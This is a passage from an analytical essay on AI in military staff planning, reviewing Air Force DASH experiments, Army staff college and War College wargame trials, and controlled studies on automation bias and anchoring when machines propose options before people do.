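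But the scenario also included satellites, ships and Army missile batteries that air battle managers don't normally deal with. Several of them said this was eye-opening, and a printed list of what was available might have had some of the same effect. To separate the effects, the Air Force could give every crew the same list and the same problem. Half would see the machine's options immediately, and the other half would first write down one of their own. Researchers could then count how many substantially different ideas each group considered. The Air Force's human performance researchers already collected data on how people worked with the software in DASH-2. If they recorded final choices, they could at least check how often crews picked the option at the top of the software's list.

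### Three hundred options for each problem

Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At an assumed 30 seconds per solution, a battle manager would need two and a half hours to check 300 solutions and 50 hours to check all 6,000. The assumed time is probably too short, since a person might need longer to notice that cloud will blind a sensor.

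The experiment posed 20 problems in an hour, which left three minutes for each. At 30 seconds per solution, one person could read six of the 300 solutions to each problem. Ohlund said the machines ranked their recommendations according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. In practice, that ranking determines which options people read, and the other 294 go unread unless someone looks for them.

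A good ranking would put the valid options near the top. If the ranking is unrelated to validity and 70 percent of the list is valid, the chance that the top six are all valid is only about 12 percent. More awkwardly, the top six may be almost the same. A program could reach 300 solutions by combining five aircraft with four weapons, three routes and five departure times. If one aircraft scores best on the commander's priorities, all of the top six may use it.

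Better software could fix some of this by showing the best option for each of the five aircraft, which a person could read in two and a half minutes. As in the South Korean design, someone would still have to decide which difference matters, ideally someone who knows the mission.

Ohlund told Henley that machines can explore many courses of action while people carry out only some, which keeps options open as the situation develops. This is a sensible use for a long list, and it doesn't require people to read all of it. If a tanker has to turn back, the software can search the other 294 options for an attack that needs less fuel. But only the software would be using the full list, and crews would still choose from the few options it brings up.

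### Where the saved time goes

Officials often say that faster software will free people for the parts of war that need a human. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, Colonel Jonathan Zall said he wanted it to free operators for high-level decisions that require moral judgment. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force made a similar point after DASH-3. If they are right, showing people the machine's options could even give them more time to think of their own.

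Claude's figures allow a rough test. The table again assumes that reading a machine option takes 30 seconds and writing an option by hand takes the average of 320 seconds. The last row bases the machine's drafting time on the DASH-2 rate of 20 problems an hour.

| Way of working on one problem | People drafting | Machine drafting | People reading machine options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human options, no machine | 16 min | 0 | 0 | 16 min |
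| Ten machine options | 0 | 8 s | 5 min | 5 min 8 s |
| One human option, then ten machine options | 5 min 20 s | 8 s | 5 min | 10 min 28 s |
| 300 machine options, all read | 0 | 3 min | 150 min | 153 min |

With 10 machine options, the software saves time. The crew has almost 11 minutes left after reading them, enough to write two options of its own and finish within 16. It could also write one before looking at the machine's and finish more than five minutes early. In a crew of two or more, one person could draft while another reads, as in the parallel order. The software stops saving time at about 31 options, because reading more than that takes longer than writing three by hand. The argument therefore holds if somebody keeps the list short, and whoever or whatever shortens it has a lot of influence over the result.

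The saved time also has to go to thinking. In DefenseScoop's account of MASH, automation let people focus on strategic decisions, but comments from Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, suggest that the time went into more taskings, or assigned jobs. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, it could complete five or six in the same time, though some of that gain may have come from a week's practice.

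This may well be the right use of it. A battle manager who leaves five targets waiting to think of another way to hit the first one could get people killed. But faster software won't by itself lead crews to write more options of their own, because in a busy fight another tasking usually fills the time. A commander who wants crews to write their own options would have to set aside time for it and accept fewer completed taskings. If Sochia's team needed 10 minutes for each tasking with the software, and spent another 10 writing its own option before looking at the machine's, it would complete three taskings an hour instead of six, which is still about three times as many as it completed by hand.

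## Staff college trials with AI before and after the students' options

The US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, teaches mid-career officers to plan as a staff. It has tried AI before and after COA development. In one trial, software did the mission analysis that precedes it. In the other, students spent three days developing options, then used software to judge how the options would fare in a wargame.

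Both trials ran on Vantage, Palantir's data platform for the Army. Students used it to build agents, which here means language models with standing instructions and a library of documents, such as field manuals and the mission order.

### Fourteen students by hand, two with agents

Weist, an instructor at the college, and Kepley, a student there, describe the first trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did the mission analysis with minimal help from AI. Two others built agents to produce a rival briefing for the same scenario.

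| Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All the scenario documents, doctrine and the commander's guidance | Assessments for each staff function, tasks, constraints, assumptions, shortfalls and risks |
| Intelligence | The base order, its intelligence annex and doctrine | The enemy's likely positions, key terrain, obstacles, valuable targets and intelligence gaps |
| Combined | The output of the first two agents | A timeline, the problem and mission statements, and proposed criteria for evaluating COAs |
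| Briefing | The other agents' products | Slides |

This chain is efficient, but it can pass on mistakes. In Pitts's example, if the overall agent misses the line about the engineers, the combined agent's problem statement will omit it too. The briefing agent can't catch the error because it has no access to the original documents.

Weist and Kepley say the human staff took about 5 hours, but the parts they list add up to 5.5: 4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour making slides and half an hour of rehearsal. Perhaps the total leaves out the rehearsal. The pair using agents took 2 hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products, and listed no time for rehearsing or checking.

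The saving in labour is larger than the saving in time. Fourteen people working for 5 hours used 70 person-hours, compared with 4 for the pair. Even if both had then spent an eight-hour day checking the output, their total would have been 20.

The quality scores are harder to interpret. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on visuals. The agents could describe a map of obstacles in words but couldn't draw it, and the intelligence section scored only 30 percent. If the visual slides also scored 30 percent and the overall figure is a simple average, those slides made up half the briefing, which is a lot to leave out when planners are about to draw courses of action on a map.

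On this scale, 100 percent means an exact match with the human product, so the agents can't earn credit for improving on it. If the human staff had missed the line about the engineers and the agents had found it, the agents' score would have fallen. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students', but the scale would count those differences against the agents. They describe no independent scoring, and no blind grading like that in the CADET test.

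Weist and Kepley also asked whether an agent could stand in for a missing specialist, and they concluded that the intelligence agent could, except for the visuals. They could judge this because they had a human staff's analysis to compare it with. A staff without an intelligence officer would have more trouble telling whether the agent was right.

### A machine-written problem statement and criteria

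The combined agent did not propose a course of action, but the problem statement and the evaluation criteria would limit the options planners drafted later.

Spurlin (2017), who teaches at the same college, argues in *The Problem Statement* that the wording of a problem affects the solutions people come up with, and he warns against putting part of a solution into the statement. This is hard to avoid. His own sample problem is how an armoured brigade can seize crossing sites on a river to support an artillery brigade's fire. If the order left the choice open, the artillery might be able to do its job from the near bank, but a planner who starts from that problem statement will look for ways to take the crossings.

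The criteria can then reinforce the same assumption. *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025) treats the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the evaluation criteria as the same set of risks in three formats. For example, if the staff expects an enemy reserve to arrive 30 minutes after the breach begins, Barton would make 30 minutes the benchmark for setting up a hasty defence. Suppose one option takes 60 minutes to set up the defence but also sends aircraft to destroy a bridge on the reserve's route, delaying its arrival to 90 minutes. The defenders would be ready 30 minutes before the reserve arrived, but the option would still fail the benchmark. If an agent wrote that criterion, it would have helped reject a good plan without proposing any plan itself.

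According to Barton, staffs write the criteria during mission analysis, before anyone has a plan to favour, to avoid bias. This still works if a machine writes the criteria, but it doesn't help if the problem statement is wrong, because the criteria will repeat the mistake. Spurlin adds that the MDMP doesn't return to the problem statement after the mission analysis briefing, so planners may never have an obvious moment to notice the mistake.

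The AI briefing also lacked some elements, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the agents' instructions for these omissions. Barton holds that the criteria should mirror the risks, so the missing assessments cast some doubt on the criteria too.

Human staffs don't always take problem statements seriously. Barton recalls a bored executive officer showing one to the commander and offering to click to the next slide, just before the commander berated the staff for its poor work. A clear statement from an agent might be better, but its fluent wording could also make it easier to move on without examining it.

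Spurlin suggests that people silently write down their own ideas about the problem before sharing them with the group. A staff could do this for ten minutes before reading the agent's version, so that humans would go first in defining the problem as well as in developing the options.

The published results end with the two briefings, so they can't show whether the agents' problem statement would have led to different courses of action. Researchers could test this by giving some staff groups the students' statement and others the agents', then comparing the courses of action the groups write.

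### Three days of planning, then nine turns

Instructors Williams and Joyce and four students describe the second trial in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Thirty-two officers in two staff groups planned for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. The force's mission was to break through an enemy's long-range defences and reopen access by sea. The officers developed courses of action over three days and tested them on 12 November 2025.

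For each turn, the students entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet. An operator sent these to a Vantage agent, which adjudicated the turn, deciding what happened. It returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel, fresh intelligence and what the commander should ask next. The officers questioned the result, corrected it where necessary and went on to the next turn. A turn took 15 to 25 minutes.

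Williams and colleagues report nine full turns and one partial branch completed with AI in less than three hours. The branch was a variation in which chemical, biological or nuclear contamination hit a supply hub. Groups working without AI at the same time finished two turns at most, and many finished only one.

The nine turns may be a combined figure, since the account says both groups completed nine "in total". If each group played its own game, they averaged 4.5 turns, slightly more than double the best result without AI. If they played one game together, 32 officers worked on it, and the account doesn't give the size of the other teams. The claimed fivefold increase holds only if nine is the right number to compare with two. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), the Army's own account, uses a different baseline of about two turns per exercise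 day in standard games with dice.

Even doubling the number of turns would be useful. On the sixth turn, the agent's output showed a serious fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students responsible for supply had not noticed. The agent was acting as a critic of the students' existing plan, a role that some accounts of Thunderforge describe. But some groups stopped after two turns, so the discovery may owe more to the extra turns than to the agent's skill. A logistics spreadsheet that tracked fuel might also have shown the shortage. The published account doesn't say whether anyone checked the shortage by hand or changed the plan because of it.

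The same caution applies to the claim that students with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches. Williams and colleagues don't say who counted them or whether the other groups tested the same plans. Suppose a group without AI found 10 risks in two turns, or five per turn. A group with AI that found 40 percent more would have 14, or about 1.6 per turn over nine turns. Later turns probably reveal fewer new risks, so the lower rate needn't mean the students were paying less attention. It does suggest that a group without AI might also have found many of the extra risks if it had more time.

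### Nine turns as 900

Williams and colleagues also write that the agent ran hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations within each turn, making nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation with new random numbers to see how much the result varies. For example, if ten missiles each have a 30 percent chance of destroying their target, three will succeed on average, and repeated runs will show that the number is usually between one and five.

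This is useful, but running one turn 100 times is not the same as playing 100 turns, because nobody makes a new decision between runs. The 900 figure therefore counts only repeated dice rolls. The commander might pull the fleet back if five missiles get through, but press on if only one does. A real turn includes that choice, and the next turn starts from it.

It is also unclear whether the agent rolled any dice. A language model can write a convincing table of probabilities without running a simulation. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers that followed 15 standard statistical patterns. When each model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed the test for about one of the 15. When asked for one number at a time, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. The usual remedy is to have the model write code that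 calls a proper random-number generator. The college's agent may have had such a tool, but Williams and colleagues don't mention one among its five components. They do list tables of missile probabilities, which would help with the averages but wouldn't generate random outcomes.

### How the officers corrected the agent

The officers intervened often. They made the enemy more lethal when the agent underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and they raised loss estimates that looked too low. They told the agent not to move supply bases without an order. They checked results against the missile tables. When the conversation grew too long for the model's memory, they had to restate the situation.

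The students had spent three days on their plans, so they were well placed to do this and would notice if a supply base moved.

But Williams and colleagues describe validation meetings of only 60 to 90 seconds, and reading 1,200 words at a normal pace takes about five minutes. Even if the officers had read the output beforehand or divided it among themselves, they could easily have missed errors less obvious than a moving base.

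The optimism about losses was probably not a one-off, since earlier versions at the college had also favoured the friendly side too much. In a separate trial, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), Weist, Kepley and another student gave the same plan to two agents, one with a detailed list of friendly actions and the other with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff judged the second agent's results far more realistic. If this holds more generally, a staff that describes its plan thoroughly will get a more favourable result than one that describes it briefly, which is the opposite of what a test should do.

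The same trial shows how hard it is to check an adjudication. Three friendly companies attacked more than five defending ones, and the agent left the friendly force with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent. The staff thought this was too generous. The agent explained that it had counted on fully available aircraft and artillery, and the officers realised they had made an unstated assumption that both would have little effect. When they reran the turn on that assumption, the friendly force fell to 55 percent.

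Weist and colleagues say this proved that the agent's logic was sound. It showed that the agent responded sensibly to a change in its inputs, but such a model can still overestimate what artillery achieves. To check the 75 percent, the staff would have needed an outside source, such as a separate combat model or results from past exercises. Finding the hidden assumption was still valuable, and the officers could find it only because they had their own expectation to compare with the result.

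NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway had similar trouble with rules when it let AI play a complete game by itself two weeks after the college's wargame. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the software produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It followed the rules much better once the staff had put them into a structured format. The college's standard spreadsheet and templates were probably a good idea for the same reason. But a coherent story also makes a bad adjudication hard to spot in 90 seconds.

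### Whether AI helped write the options

The wargame looks like a clear case of humans going first, with three days of planning before the AI criticized the result. Hauck likewise writes that the students "tested" courses of action with the agent.

But neither account says that the students drafted those options without AI. Their college was teaching them to use it, and some of them had helped build the agent. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the builders, told Hauck that the students had used AI "to improve and accelerate our planning". She may have meant only the wargame, or also the three days before it.

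If the students asked a language model for ideas during those three days, the trial provides much less evidence about the options people develop on their own. The test would also be weaker, because the model could miss the same thing when suggesting ideas and again when testing the options, as in the South Korean design. The instructors could have checked by asking each group to note when it first used AI and what it had written by then.

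Planning without AI wouldn't guarantee three real options either. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) says staffs he taught were accustomed to producing the one course of action the commander had directed, along with "two throwaways". A wargame can improve the directed option, but students who wrote the other two as padding have not explored much, whether or not they used AI.

### Lost skill and hidden trade-offs

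Weist and Kepley give a fair account of the risks of their own method. Staffs may fall into automation bias. Junior officers may lose the ability to analyse tasks and question assumptions if they hand that work to a model. A well-organised product may also hide conflicts between priorities that people would have discovered by arguing.

The last of these worries is the least familiar. In Spurlin's sample problem, the brigade must finish within 24 hours and keep at least 85 percent of its combat power. A fluent summary can state both requirements in one sentence without showing that they may conflict. If the only fast route is also the most dangerous, the brigade may have to choose between them, and the commander needs to know that. In a staff of 14, the officer planning the attack and the officer responsible for protecting the force would probably argue about this, but a team of two students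 and four agents may have nobody to raise it.

Weist and Kepley answer that these risks are manageable if people validate the output, learn to write good instructions and make the final decision themselves. They think AI could even sharpen officers' skills by taking over routine summarising, leaving them more time for creative problem framing, visuals and ethical judgment.

That could happen, but they didn't test it in their trial, which compared two briefings from one exercise. To find out whether skills grew or shrank, they would have had to test the students before and after, with no agents available the second time. They also report no examples of hidden trade-offs that the two teams caught or missed. The trial is also somewhat at odds with part of their answer, because the combined agent wrote the problem statement, and framing the problem is one of the jobs they want to reserve for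 people.

Another test at the college gives the answer some support. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group without an intelligence officer that had Claude judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. Claude updated its judgment as 40 pieces of news arrived. The students disagreed with Claude about how much the enemy's bridging equipment mattered and had to explain why they thought it was wrong. This is close to the kind of argument Weist and Kepley want to preserve. Noll and McConnell believe it improved the students' critical thinking, but they didn't measure this and had no comparison group.

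Studies outside the military show what a proper test might look like. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half had an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and persisted less.

By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without it by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still relevant here because the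 college's agents wrote text.

None of this proves that officers would lose planning skills over a career. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that worse performance right after using AI doesn't by itself establish lasting loss, and fractions are very different from mission analysis. The worry and the answer to it are both reasonable, and the college has no data yet favouring either.

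Weist was blunter two months later in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), where he describes an exercise in which an AI agent played the headquarters above a division staff of 61 students. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, though they had rarely exceeded three in earlier years. He counts the extra depth as a gain but warns that relying too heavily on such tools could produce "voluminous but shallow products" and erode the repeated human deliberation through which officers learn.

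In the meantime, 130 students at the college have completed a new elective in which they built agents for their next units, Hauck (2026) reports in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. Williams and colleagues want AI-enabled wargaming to become the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year. If that happens, no groups will be left working by hand for comparison. The college could keep a few groups working by hand, and then have every group plan the last exercise of the year without agents.

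## An Army War College game in which the machine's first plan anchored the team

The staff college trials left no record of what the students had in mind before they used AI. The US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, which teaches more senior officers, has had a similar difficulty. But in *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), two officers who work there, describe a team that took its first plan from a language model and was slow to give it up. They use the case to argue that planners should think about a problem before they consult a machine.

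### The Pacific game of 18 July 2025

The game was part of a course for officers who serve on the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army forces across a whole region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that gives military users a language model on a classified network. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan returned a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised the plan was flawed, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the episode delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game.

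The remark is good evidence of automation bias in one person, who answered a known flaw by citing the machine's approval. Anchoring is harder to establish, since a team can keep a bad plan for half an hour just because nobody has added up the ships. The players' next steps would be better evidence. If they trimmed the machine's plan to fit the ships they had, it was still influencing them, but if they went back to the problem and drew up a different plan, the anchoring was weak. Wilcox and Metcalf don't describe the plan the team ended up with.

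They also mention no team that worked without Donovan. Such a team might have spotted the shortage sooner or made the same mistake, as staffs did long before AI. The observers were not neutral, either. Two months earlier, in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Wilcox and a colleague had warned that officers under the strain of combat would tend to accept a machine's solutions. That's no reason to doubt the quotation, but people notice what they expect to see. Wilcox and Metcalf write that the lesson is clear, but their later description of their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential" is more accurate.

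The game doesn't show whether a waiting period before using AI works. Nobody outside the room knows whether the players had written an option of their own by the time they could use Donovan. If they had, the machine's plan pushed aside a human one, which would count against the human-first order. If they had only read the scenario and talked, the game followed the machine-first order with a delay.

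It does suggest a problem with time-based rules, since planners can sit out a waiting period without thinking of anything. An instructor could instead allow the tool once the team hands in a sketch, which would also leave a record of what the team thought beforehand.

The timing also matters because the team was doing operational design, in which planners define the problem and choose a broad approach. A bad first idea at that stage could do as much harm as a faulty problem statement.

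### What the college already knew about Donovan

The organisers were cautious in July because of a game in late May 2025, when the US Army War College tried Donovan for a week with US Army North, the theatre army for North America. The college's *Issue Papers* call that game the first classified wargame to focus on war plans at that level.

Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, list three weaknesses that the May game exposed. Donovan didn't calculate, so its answers about how long a unit would take to move were guesses. It couldn't reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The Pentagon experiment that funded the licences couldn't fund further development, and Wilcox and Pfaff say Donovan didn't improve as a result.

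A tool that can't do arithmetic could be expected to produce a plan that ignores resources. If the organisers had told the July players about this weakness, the players' trust in the plan is more worrying. If not, a short warning might have prevented the problem. Wilcox and Metcalf seem to think a warning wouldn't be enough, since they advise "breaking" models in training so that planners watch them fail before relying on them.

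GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is far behind current models. Many newer systems can write and run a short program to do the arithmetic, so they should be less likely to make this mistake. Planners would not necessarily use them more carefully, though.

 

A more reliable tool gives people less reason to check. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional duty officer whose AI has been right all week and now recommends a strike she suspects is a trap. Its record makes the recommendation hard to refuse. With a better model, deferring to it would be right more often, but the occasional bad plan would probably be harder to catch.

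### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

On 1 July 2025, students in a basic course for Army strategists had to propose how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack, with an AI system called Donovan to help them. They settled on a far less aggressive policy than the one Donovan first recommended. That recommendation may still have influenced them, since they might have proposed something even milder without it.

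At the end, the lead facilitator pointed out that the students had left out Taiwan, which was also missing from the scenario, their papers, and Donovan's output. Although the students had rejected Donovan's proposal, they shared its most important omission.

Donovan probably didn't cause the omission, but it failed to correct a gap that people already had. The facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. Following Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to treat AI output as a synthesis of planners' own potential blind spots would have given the students false confidence on 1 July, because the output had the same blind spot.

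### Whether a model can raise what the scenario leaves out

Wilcox and Metcalf think the cause is that language models reason inductively, by predicting from past observations. They argue that command also needs *abductive* reasoning, which they describe as deciding in the face of the unknown. Philosophers usually use the word for reasoning from a surprising fact to its best explanation. For example, if a cyberattack shut down the ports that supply American forces in the Pacific, an officer might infer that China was preparing to move against Taiwan.

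However, Taiwan is a poor example of something unknown to the model. The scenario didn't mention it, but people have written about a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan for decades, and GPT-4o's training data must have included a great deal of that writing. The students missed it too, though they could presumably reason abductively.

War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* describes another War College game, Pacific Strategy, which spent three days on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The students planned mostly by hand, and the faculty used a language model to help judge the results. After the faculty had decided how the fighting went, the model wrote a detailed report of a failed southern landing and two partial footholds further north. The model could write about Taiwan without difficulty once the scenario included it, though this doesn't show that it would have introduced Taiwan unprompted.

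The faculty had told that model to prioritize the scenario and course material. Such an instruction keeps a model on topic but also makes it more likely to omit anything the scenario doesn't mention. If Donovan had similar instructions on 1 July, they could explain the omission, and it would not have to reflect a general limit on machine reasoning.

Wilcox and Metcalf also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. They conclude that a machine built on patterns can't be relied on for such decisions. But if the past has no useful pattern, an officer's experience also loses some of its value. Some officers can surely make intuitive leaps, as Wilcox and Metcalf would answer, but in this exercise it was the facilitator who noticed the gap, helped by having seen other classes.

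They go on to say that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights if the model is limited. Researchers could easily test this by giving the scenario to several models, asking each what else China might want from the attack, and counting how often Taiwan comes up. If it came up regularly, the remedy would be a better question. A harder test would use an invented country and dispute, so that the model couldn't draw on anything written about the real one. The two War College exercises don't settle the general claim about abduction.

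### Thinking first when the staff is short of time

The advice to think first doesn't depend on that claim. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to spend time on a problem before "running it by" the AI, because output that seems authoritative from the start can hide what the planners haven't considered. They add that a person will have to brief the plan and take responsibility for the consequences, so planners who feel their understanding slipping should stop and work without the machine. An officer could check their understanding by trying to explain the plan without looking at the screen.

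*Neocentaur* goes further and suggests keeping purely generative course-of-action tools away from planning and supply teams, and giving those teams software that calculates reliably instead. A talented planner can take several hours to work out the time and fuel an infantry brigade needs to get from an airport to its battle positions, while suitable software could do it in seconds. Like CADET, such software would save time without proposing the first course of action.

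*Neocentaur* also includes the case against thinking first. A division operations officer said that when a headquarters is short of people or experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". If a tool could take over everything from mission analysis to COA development, the staff could spend that time supporting units in contact with the enemy. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* adds that superior weapons won't save a force whose enemy has better and faster information.

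Wilcox, Metcalf and a colleague concede part of this in Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*. They discuss "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. The person adds nothing when the team has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. They accept that machine-led work may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, and object to it mainly at the strategic level.

But a staff too busy to draft a plan may also be too busy to edit one properly, in which case it will simply adopt the machine's. The same article describes analysts who spent an average of 20 seconds reviewing each target proposed by Lavender, an Israeli AI system, and often checked only that the target was a man. The players in the July game were in a classroom, not in combat, and they still didn't see the flaw until half an hour into play.

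The objection is also weakest in the setting Wilcox and Metcalf observed, because theatre-level planning, as with Thunderforge, usually leaves time for an hour of drafting.

### Two officers drafting separately

A staff in contact with the enemy could instead have two officers sketch their own plan on a map for 20 minutes while the others run the tool and support the units that are fighting. This takes 40 person-minutes and adds no delay if the sketch is ready by the time the others have checked the machine's plan.

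The two officers could draw the main effort and name the resource that would run out first, instead of writing a complete course of action as the planners in the river-crossing example tried to do. A note on resources might have exposed the July plan's flaw within minutes.

A small headquarters may not have two people to spare who can draft well. Their rough sketch would also be compared with a polished document, and the judges in the CADET test may have given extra credit for neatness, so whoever makes the decision should probably look at the sketch first.

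A reply posted under War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), the page for a podcast with Wilcox and Metcalf, describes a similar academic exercise at the college, in which an international student had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The results were broadly similar, though they differed in emphasis and varied greatly in detail.

This could mean that the agents planned about as well as trained officers, or that both teams took the same conventional approach. The Taiwan exercise is a reason not to treat agreement as proof that a plan is complete. If separate drafting is meant to find what the machine missed, it would help to choose drafters whose backgrounds differ from the rest of the staff's, such as a supply officer or someone who has served in the region.

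The college has also tested an AI adviser in a seminar, which War Room (2024) describes as meant to ask its user good questions. A staff could use such an adviser from the start and still write the first option itself. A question like "Have you considered the eastern port?" is already a proposal, so the questions would need careful wording.

Better evidence may come from later games. Wilcox and Pfaff announced one for spring 2026, for the new Western Hemisphere Command, that would set standards for evaluating such systems, but the college doesn't appear to have published the results. Even Scale AI, which makes Donovan, complains in *Agentic Warfare* of "too little comparative evidence" and asks there, as in its white paper, for trials of staffs with and without AI. Organisers could easily have two officers draft plans in another room without the machine, to get at least a rough idea of what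 the team might have proposed on its own.

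## What controlled studies show about who proposes first

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns military planners to see a machine's options before or after drafting their own. The controlled studies that vary this order come from other fields, mainly writing and medical diagnosis, and their findings apply only partly to military staffs.

Accounts without random assignment are hard to interpret. In one War on the Rocks account of planning teams, some users may have got better results from an AI tool because they persisted with it or because they were better planners.

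### Cadets who always answered first

The closest military experiment is about trust in advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, showed 236 West Point cadets ten pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

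The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education. They switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing, but it made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust AI about as much as they should, and suggest that the cadets' training helps. Skill at the task could also explain part of the result. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the comparison group got 52 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the comparison group had good reason to take advice.

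This is mildly reassuring about automation bias in future officers working under time pressure. It provides little evidence about anchoring, because every participant answered before seeing the advice and could only choose between friend and enemy, with no way to propose another option.

### Three ideas before the model's

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, varied when people could start using GPT-4. They asked 60 people to write ideas supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use the model from the start, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own first, much as an instructor might ask a team for a sketch before allowing the tool.

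People who wrote first finished with 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who started with the model. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time even if the order made no difference, so it is suggestive at best. Those who wrote first also spent about two minutes longer, and produced 0.47 ideas per minute compared with 0.40 for the other group. The variety within each person's list didn't differ reliably between the groups.

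The clearer result was that people who started with the model wrote ideas more like the model's, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Qin and colleagues say they measured how similar a person's idea was to each idea the model had offered that person, squared these similarities, added them up and took the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four machine ideas scores √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6. With nine machine ideas, it would score 0.9. People who had the model from the beginning may well have asked it for more ideas, which would have raised their scores even if they borrowed no more from each one.

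Studies of design fixation, the tendency to stick to a narrow set of ideas, are consistent with these findings. *FocusGen* (2026) cites work by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people using AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. That study didn't vary when people used the generator, so it doesn't show that using it later would have helped.

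A first proposal probably influences a military staff too, and its influence may be stronger there because all the planners would see the same options, while Qin's participants each had their own. The study's task is a poor match for staff planning, because Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, and a planner has to get facts such as a bridge's load limit right. Participants who started with the model also felt less authorship of the result, which could matter more to an officer who has to brief the plan and answer for it.

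### Ten minutes or thirty

Staffs often have less time than they want. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether a shortage of time changes the value of thinking first. They had 393 people act as city council members. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

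Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each document cited and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Valid arguments, 10 min | Valid arguments, 30 min |
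|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.26 | 4.42 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.03 | 5.12 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who started with the chatbot did clearly better than those who got it at the end. The late group had only 3 minutes and 20 seconds with it, and 38 percent of them couldn't use it effectively.

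With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher than those who began with the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal, which is a bit too strong, because none of the differences in essay scores at 30 minutes was statistically significant on its own. There is firmer evidence that extra time helped people who began alone much more than those who began with the chatbot. The first and third rows are the fairest comparison, because in the 30-minute version both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, and only the order differed. The group that began with the chatbot seems to have gained little from its 20 minutes alone.

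Zhi and colleagues also counted arguments the chatbot had not offered. With more time, people who began alone gave about two more of these on average, while the others gave hardly any more. This difference is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears, because the list of valid arguments was limited. The more of them the chatbot mentioned, the fewer were left to count as a person's own. The totals in the table avoid this problem and show a smaller gap.

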